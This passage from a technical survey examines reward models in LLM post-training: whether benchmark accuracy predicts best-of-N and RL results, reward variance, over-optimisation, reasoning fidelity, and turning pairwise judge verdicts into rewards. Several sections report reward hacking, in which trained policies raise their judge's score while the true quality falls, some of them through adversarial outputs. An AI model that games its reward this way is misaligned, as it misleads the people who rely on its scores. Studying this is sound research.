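Li and colleagues also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with scores from a frozen copy of the same model. Its average on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Their proof improves the worst-case bound on the trained policy's shortfall, which grows in proportion to response length instead of its square. It also implies that repeating the process with the improved policy's own reward brings no further gain. Because the reward comes from the model itself, training can strengthen the model's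 existing errors and biases. The researchers suggest adding occasional corrections from people or rule-based checks, which would bring back some of the outside feedback the method aims to replace.

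## Whether a higher benchmark score means a better-trained model

Reward models with higher benchmark scores generally pick better answers in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, a very low score is a warning sign, but among reasonably good reward models the score predicts little about how well the trained policy will perform.

### Choosing among finished answers

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained only by imitation, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The prompts came from seven existing tests: two of mathematics and one each of programming, instruction following, factual recall, mixed reasoning and conversation. Each reward model picked one response per prompt, and the team graded the picks. The reward models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear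 relationship and 0 would be none.

Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality scores correlated most strongly with results on the seven tests. Mathematics scores correlated especially well with results on the mathematics and programming tests. Focus and Ties scores correlated more weakly, probably because none of the seven tests directly requires the skills they measure.

The result depends on the model that wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of those models' 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less. If a developer's policy already answers most queries well, the benchmark will probably be less predictive than the 0.87 figure suggests.

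### Seventeen training runs

Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models, then averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version that its developers had trained directly on preference pairs scored 60.3. In the table, "lineage" means the series of Tulu models that the policy belongs to.

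| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

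In the first row, the benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points and the policy scores by 1.2. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. More surprisingly, in the last row, the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score was also the best at best-of-N, yet its policy reached only 54.5, barely above the starting point.

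Across all 17 PPO runs, the correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's score is 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on reversed labels, it is −0.72, so the positive correlation comes entirely from reward models that no developer would use. For best-of-N, the correlation among the same 14 remaining reward models is still 0.65.

Other benchmarks show the same pattern. The five reward models in the last two rows score between 87.1 and 89.3 on the original RewardBench, higher than any of the nine in the first row, although all five trained worse policies.

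Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model rather than use the published reward model. The phrase "different model families" is too strong for the mismatch in these runs, because the three mismatched reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu 3 8B and differs only in its later training. The drop persisted with a weaker penalty for drifting.

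Three reward models built on one base are weak evidence for a general rule, and other results do not fit it. In the Skywork-V2 experiments described earlier, a Llama-based reward model trained a better Qwen policy than a Qwen-based one did. The plateau is also based on the best checkpoint of each run, which Malik and colleagues chose from several training settings, so their table would not show whether some policies improved and then deteriorated.

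### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran an earlier test in which people judged the trained policies. Nine reward models that did well on the original RewardBench each scored 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring response became the chosen one in a preference pair, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one.

The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs. DPO updates a policy from a fixed set of pairs without sampling new responses during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

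The ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 44-point gap between the highest and lowest means winning about 56% of comparisons. The untrained Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model, came last, and the policy trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20-billion-parameter version.

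Frick and colleagues compared these ratings with many benchmark measures. Plain accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models had almost no predictive value, even though that ranking uses the same votes. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team used a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that the weakest domain matters most because a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain.

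These figures are probably optimistic. The benchmark and the final ratings both come from Chatbot Arena users, so both reflect the same tastes. The team also tried dozens of combinations of measure and category on only nine policies, so the best combination would look good partly by chance. DPO with fixed pairs also gives a policy fewer opportunities to exploit a reward model than PPO does.

### Why the gaps between scores matter

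Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks every response correctly will always pick the best one, even if its score is only slightly higher than the next. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also use the size of the gaps between scores, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure.

Two invented reward models illustrate the difference. Both score the three sourdough responses from earlier, along with a fourth response that is gibberish:

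| Response | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| A, the best | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| B, slightly worse | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| C, wrong | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Gibberish | −1.40 | −1.96 |

The two models rank all four responses identically, so their accuracy is the same, and their scores cover the same 3-point range. Suppose the policy writes A, B and C equally often and never writes gibberish. The average score is then 1.00 under both models, but response C falls 0.90 below it under the wide model and only 0.06 below it under the narrow one. An update based on these differences is 15 times weaker with the narrow model, because nearly all of that model's range separates gibberish from the other three responses.

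Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread as the reward variance:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\right)^2\right]$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two responses that the policy writes to the same query, and 𝔼 denotes the average over such pairs. The variance is 0.42 for the wide model and about 0.0019 for the narrow one. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to

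$$\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is an average over the training queries. Reducing it to an eighth doubles the minimum time, and the 225-fold difference between the invented models makes it about six times as long. The proof holds however accurate the reward model is.

The result can also depend on the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would give A, B and C the same advantages under both invented models but also magnifies trivial differences between nearly equal responses. Razin and colleagues mostly used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. They report that the practical implications of their theory hold for GRPO too.

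The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small and fairly old language model, and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, to stand in for people's true preferences. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of responses from Pythia and from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
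|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed true reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first two passes through the training prompts, a learned reward model beat the true reward itself. It lost this advantage with longer training because the learned models' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

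After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations rest on at most seven reward functions, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow. They show that accuracy can be a poor guide to this gain, but not how often that happens among ordinary reward models.

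High reward variance does not guarantee a better-trained model either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best reward model differed between policies, as the theory predicts, because a reward model can separate one policy's typical responses well and another's poorly. This might also explain Malik and colleagues' mismatched runs, although they did not measure reward variance.

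### Errors that do no harm

Benchmark accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, published in April 2026, analyses which errors actually affect training. Two kinds are usually harmless:

- The reward model gives a response the wrong score, but the score is still below the policy's current average. Training makes such a response less likely in any case.
- The reward model misjudges a response that the policy almost never writes.

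Some errors can even help. In a simplified policy that chooses among a few fixed responses, the push that training gives to each response is

$$\text{push} = \text{probability} \times (\text{reward} - \text{average reward})$$

The researchers simulated a policy with one excellent response, one mediocre response and three bad ones. The table shows the first update, calculated once with the true rewards and once with a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response as bad.

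| Response | Probability | True reward | Push | Reward with error | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.05 | 1.0 | +0.05 | 1.0 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 | −1.0 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response is reinforced eight times as strongly as the excellent one because it is more common. In the simulation, the policy trained on the true rewards moved almost entirely to the mediocre response and stayed there for a long time, while the policy trained with the error went straight to the excellent one. By the same reasoning, a bad but common response that gets a middling score can delay training even if the score is too low for the policy to settle on it permanently.

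To test how well accuracy predicts training in practice, the researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. They measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 after relabelling its responses with ArmoRM. From the published results, the correlation between the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by gain in true reward works out as follows:

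| Policy | Rank correlation with RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +0.18 |

A separate test, in which a GPT model compared each trained policy with its starting version, also favoured some low-scoring reward models. RM-Gemma-2B has an official RewardBench 2 score of 30.6, the lowest on the list, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest, 84.1. Yet the two Llama policies and the OLMo policy all won more often against their starting versions when trained with RM-Gemma-2B:

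| Policy | Trained with RM-Gemma-2B | Trained with Skywork-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 76.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.3% | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 64.2% | 61.0% |

Choosing reward models for their low scores would be a mistake. The runs in the April experiment were short, with two passes over about 10,000 prompts and a low learning rate, which favours reward models that improve a policy quickly over those that stay reliable as training continues. Many of the differences were also small. For the Qwen policy, 12 of the 13 reward models produced gains between 2.01 and 2.26. In the Skywork-V2 developers' own experiment, which used other policies and prompts, the trained policies ranked in the same order as their reward models did on the benchmark.

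The exception was internlm2-1_8b-reward, which lowered that policy's true reward by 0.97. After training with it, the smaller Llama policy won only 0.9% of comparisons with its starting version. But it produced the largest gain of all 13 for the OLMo policy, so no single score for a reward model could have predicted both outcomes.

The researchers propose a modified accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. Accuracy on the prompts used for training also predicted those results better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark of personal preferences predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks do. They judged those results by the same kind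 of personal criteria that the benchmark uses, so some of the agreement comes from that overlap.

### Too much optimisation

An older worry is how hard a policy can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which the reward model's score rises while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure in detail how it develops. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

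Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score then followed these curves:

$$\text{best-of-}N:\; R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model erode it. Both curves rise and then fall. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything.

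For best-of-N, the divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so its square root, *d*, is about 1.35 for 16 responses. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would be 0.99 with 16 responses and would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400. Gao and colleagues tested their formula with up to 60,000 responses. Choosing among 16 is mild optimisation compared with that, which may be one reason benchmark scores predict its results well.

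In these experiments, penalizing the policy for drifting stopped it earlier on the same curve but did not give a better gold score for the same amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods such as DPO, which train a policy without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these policies.

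### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes out its reasons, so developers can check those as well as its verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A benchmark would count this as a success, but a policy trained with this reward model could learn to add bullet points.

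To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark item, then check whether a judge's reasons covered the same decisive points. Their fidelity score is the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons pass:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of right verdicts with unsound reasons})$$

Two judges with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, differed widely in how often they gave sound reasons for their correct verdicts. Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1% of items but gave unsound reasons for 40.0% of those verdicts, for a fidelity of 44.5%. RRM-32B, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge described earlier, was right on 74.7% but gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of those verdicts, for a fidelity of 30.6%. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter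 policy. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated.

Across all the judges tested in training, fidelity predicted the policy's average score on eight tests far better than accuracy did. The last two columns show the correlations without RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
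|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preference | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The published correlations are based on only seven judges, six of which are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Without RRM-32B, fidelity is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but most of its advantage on HelpSteer3 disappears. The check also depends on what Gemini 3 Pro identifies as important. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could fail the check if it reaches the right verdict for a different but valid reason.

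Lai and colleagues provide stronger support by changing the reward model's training. They rewarded some judges for right verdicts alone and others only when their reasons were sound as well. Among 14-billion-parameter judges, training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of right verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Requiring sound reasons lowered that share to 29.2%. The starting policy averaged 53.9. Training raised the average to 61.7 with the judge that needed sound reasons and to 59.4 with the verdict-only judge. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6, respectively. Most of the improvement was in conversation, while scores on competition mathematics fell slightly below the starting policy's.

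The small number of reward models is a problem for most of these correlations. A standard formula gives the following 95% confidence intervals, which treat the reward models as independent samples:

| Correlation | Reward models | Published value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and best-of-N | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| PPE accuracy and human votes | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
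| HelpSteer3 accuracy and trained policy | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3 fidelity and trained policy | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

Many of the reward models share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger. Only the best-of-N result gives a reasonably precise estimate. Each additional data point for reinforcement learning requires training and testing another policy, and Frick and colleagues stopped at nine because of the cost.

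## Using generative reward models inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response the policy generates. A scalar reward model computes one directly, but many generative reward models only pick the better of two responses. To train with these models, developers have to convert the preferences into numbers, and the conversion method can matter more than whether the reward model is scalar or generative.

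### The probability of beating a reference

The usual method, described in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is to compare each sampled response with a reference response. For each query, the current policy writes the reference by always taking the most probable next token. The judge then reads the two responses together, and the reward is the token-probability score described earlier, here the probability that the judge names the sampled response as the winner. If the judge answers immediately, a response slightly better than the reference might get 0.6 and a much better one 0.9, which gives GRPO a usable range of rewards.

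The probability of a judge's verdict token is a poor graded score when the judge reasons in writing first. The reasoning usually ends in a definite conclusion that the verdict token only repeats, so the probability is near 0 or 1 even if the comparison was close. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured this in a related model that reasons about one response at a time and then labels its quality. The probability of a positive label was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%, leaving 11.7% in between.

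Suppose four responses get probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. Their GRPO advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the last response but doesn't learn which of the other three is best. If all four beat the reference, they might get 0.999, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997. GRPO magnifies these meaningless differences into advantages of 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51.

One remedy is to leave out the reasoning. GRAM, a generative reward model that Wang, Gan and colleagues trained partly on unlabelled data, outputs only a verdict token, so its probabilities stay graded. But this loses the accuracy that written reasoning can add.

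Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested how much a generative reward model's accuracy helps in training. They built a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter language model and the same preference labels. The generative one was much better at picking the right response on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But when they used each model as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the scalar model scored 30.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, and the one trained with the generative model scored 31.4%.

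### Counting wins

Wang, Zhu and colleagues propose using the judge only to rank responses. Their main method works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one query (eight in the main experiments).
2. The judge compares every pair, and a program randomly decides which response appears first. The judge can also vote several times on each pair, with the majority deciding.
3. A program counts each response's wins and multiplies the count by a constant α, set to 0.1.
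4. If the verdicts contradict each other, the program finds a consistent ranking and counts how many responses each one outranks.

In symbols, with *yᵢ* ≻ *yⱼ* meaning that the judge prefers *yᵢ*, the reward before any correction is

$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

The four sourdough responses used earlier to compare a "wide" and a "narrow" scalar model have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins if the judge ranks them correctly. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the best response has an advantage of (3 − 1.5) / 1.12 = 1.34. Multiplying all the wins by 0.1 doesn't change the advantages, because the factor cancels. The last two columns give the advantages that GRPO would compute from the two scalar models' scores.

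| Response | Wins | Advantage from wins | From the wide model | From the narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the best | 3 | 1.34 | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| B, slightly worse | 2 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| C, wrong | 1 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| Gibberish | 0 | −1.34 | −1.52 | −1.73 |

The narrow model reinforces the wrong answer almost as strongly as the best one. Counting wins avoids this but exaggerates small differences, since A and B end up as far apart as B and C. Wang, Zhu and colleagues are only partly right that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another. Any consistent ranking of four responses gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether the responses are nearly identical or very different.

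The constant α multiplies the reward a response gets for its rank. It should have no effect under GRPO, which normalizes rewards within each group, but training got worse when the team raised α above 1. They attribute this to amplified noise. Another possible reason is that some of their policies also received a bonus of 1 for using the required format. When α is 0.1, the best of eight responses gets 0.7 for its rank, which is less than the format bonus. When α is 10, it gets 70, and the bonus is small by comparison.

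#### Resolving cycles

A judge can prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Each response then has one win, and the ranking is lost. Votes help to break such a cycle. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair:

| Pair | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 7 to 1 | 6 |
| Q over R | 6 to 2 | 4 |
| R over P | 5 to 3 | 2 |

The program starts with the largest margin and places P above Q, then Q above R. Those two decisions imply that P is above R, so the program discards the third result. The final order, P, Q, R, overrules 8 of the 24 votes, fewer than any other order would. This shortcut is fast but does not always find the order that overrules the fewest votes. Without it, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

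#### Anchor responses

Comparing every pair in a group of *m* responses takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight responses and 496 for 32. Wang, Zhu and colleagues reduce this number by comparing each response only with *n* anchor responses that a fixed reference model wrote for the same query before training. A response's reward is the number of anchors it beats, multiplied by α, and the group needs *m* × *n* comparisons.

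Anchors reduce the number of calls only if there are few of them, which for a group of eight responses means three or fewer. The main experiments used eight anchors for eight responses, which takes 64 comparisons, more than twice as many as comparing all the pairs. The paper describes the number of all-pairs comparisons as growing like *m* log *m*, but its formula grows with the square of *m*.

Another advantage of fixed anchors is that a response of a given quality earns the same expected reward throughout training. If a policy's responses are compared only with its own samples, that reward falls as the policy improves, because the other samples get better. But the policy could improve until every response beats all the anchors. The rewards would then be equal, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

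### What ranking gains

The table compares policies trained from the same version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 8-billion-parameter reward models. The policies reasoned before answering, but the reward models received only the answers, not the reasoning. The first three tests measure open-ended conversation, MMLU-Redux measures knowledge, and MATH-500 measures mathematics.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training hours |
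|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Probability of beating a reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| The same, judge without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 | – |
| Wins over all pairs | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
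| Wins over anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, replacing the scalar model with a generative one adds 2.6 points. Replacing the probability with wins over anchors adds another 3.6, and voting adds 1.9, which together raise the score from 35.8% to 41.3%. On MMLU-Redux, ranking mostly prevents a loss, since the scalar and probability rewards both left the policy below its starting score. Surprisingly, the anchor runs were also faster than the all-pairs runs, despite using more comparisons. This may be because a comparison with an anchor can begin as soon as the response is finished.

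The scalar and generative models learned from the same 40,500 preference labels, but the generative models also learned from people's written explanations of their choices. This extra information makes the comparison with the scalar model uneven, but it does not affect the comparison between probabilities and wins, which used the same kind of judge for both.

A further test gave the probability method as many judge calls as ranking used. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the probability method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while ranking reached 36.4% with all pairs and 35.8% with anchors. Extra computation alone therefore does not explain ranking's gain. Averaging several reasoned judgements should also restore some intermediate values, so extreme probabilities may be only part of the problem. Comparison with a single reference can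 divide the group into better and worse responses, but it gives little information about the order within each part.

#### Reusing earlier judgements

*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a way to rank responses that takes less compute. For each query, the system keeps a list of earlier responses in order of quality, which initially holds four. The judge places each new response in a gap in this list, and directly compares new responses only when they fall in the same gap. If eight responses fall into five gaps in groups of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the judge needs eight calls to place them and two more to order the responses in the gaps that hold more than one.

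The list also grows as the policy improves. When responses rank above everything on the list, the method adds the best of them to the top, so the policy cannot outperform all its anchors for long. After four passes through the queries, the average list had 7.5 responses. In tests with Qwen3-8B as the policy, comparing all pairs was the strongest of the older ranking methods, and the new method nearly matched it with less than half as many judge tokens.

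Ranking responses also worked better than scoring each one separately. The policy trained with ranking reached 82.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 74.2 for the best of five methods that used separate scores. But the same language model judged responses in both training and the final tests, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning that model's preferences.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) builds rewards from tournaments among the sampled responses. *IRPM* (2026) uses preference pairs to train a judge that scores each response on its own, so policy training needs no comparisons. DeepSeek-GRM's scores from 1 to 10 can also be used as rewards without conversion.

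### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Developers can also avoid the conversion by using a training algorithm that accepts verdicts. In online DPO, the policy writes two new responses to a query, the judge picks the better one, and the algorithm makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The pairs change as the policy does, unlike the fixed pairs in the DPO described earlier.

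Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO to test which judges train the best writers of short stories. Their experiment had three layers:

- A 32-billion-parameter "Gold" judge learned from 21,000 pairs of stories on Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
- The Gold judge relabelled about 21,800 other pairs, which the team used to train judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. One version of each judge gave only a verdict, and another reasoned first.
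- The smaller judges then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for about 460 steps. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the system dropped pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out.

All the models came from the Qwen3 family. Every ten steps, the Gold judge compared the policies' stories, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. A larger gap between two policies' ratings means the higher-rated one is more likely to win a comparison.

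Judges that reasoned agreed with the Gold judge more often on fixed pairs at every size. Yet the answer-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight settings:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
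| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the stored comparisons. Each setting has one training run per type of judge, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

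The same mismatch appeared within a single judge's training. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the Gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. This is a more specific case of the weak link between a judge's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains, since both versions are the same type of judge.

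Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its Gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The policy was evidently learning to raise its own judge's rating in ways that did not raise its Gold rating. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, much earlier than the smaller ones.

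Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that because training rewarded only the verdict, the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that lead to correct labels on human stories but are unreliable on new kinds of text. A bonus meant to reward reasoning judges for being right in both orders had almost no effect, because it doubled every correct reward in a GRPO group and that factor cancels just as α does.

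#### Larger judges and looser constraints

Judge size mattered for both answer-only and reasoning judges, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge performed best. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter version slightly outperformed the largest, with a peak score of 1,507 against 1,451.

Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 runs, using the average of each run's five highest ratings:

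| | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of the policy's size | +176 | +119 |
| Each doubling of the judge's size | +136 | +116 |

The title calls these relationships scaling laws, but the formula has six adjustable parameters fitted to 16 runs, so it is better read as a summary of this experiment than as a prediction.

A separate set of runs varied β, which controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy near its starting point. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, which loosens this constraint, raised the peak Gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Within this range, the tighter constraint reduced the policy's improvement on net.

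#### How far the result can be trusted

The ranking depends entirely on the Gold judge, which is also an answer-only Qwen3 model. The smaller answer-only judges may share biases with it that are unrelated to writing quality, and policies trained with those judges would then get higher ratings for matching the biases. Raychev and colleagues checked this with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, on 80 pairs of stories. It chose the story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). That is too few comparisons to confirm or rule out a modest advantage, and the second judge came from the same model family and also answered without reasoning.

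The answer-only judges learned by imitating the correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, so the experiment cannot show that reasoning itself caused the difference. A policy could also earn high Gold ratings without writing varied stories. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the answer-only judge had the same opening line.

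An earlier experiment found nearly the opposite. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, while those trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving according to a reference judge. The latter improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then faster. Raychev and colleagues' main runs were too short to show such a late improvement.

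The choice of reference judge may also explain part of the disagreement. The earlier experiment used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, so in both experiments the better type of judge was the one that resembled the reference. Some of the continued improvement may not be real, because *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) attributes some of those policies' success to adversarial outputs, which exploit weaknesses in the judges. Neither experiment shows whether a reasoning judge trains a policy that people would prefer.

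### Generative reward models in deployed systems

DeepSeek has used its own language models as judges since at least 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used DeepSeek-V3 with voting to give the model feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions. Using six votes raised the model's RewardBench accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later model series, describes a more complete change, in which the policy itself acts as the generative reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to respond and to judge. Rules and test cases still provide rewards for tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models and prepared training data with rubrics. DeepSeek reports that this approach needs only a small, varied set of human annotations because the model can apply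 its reasoning ability to judging.

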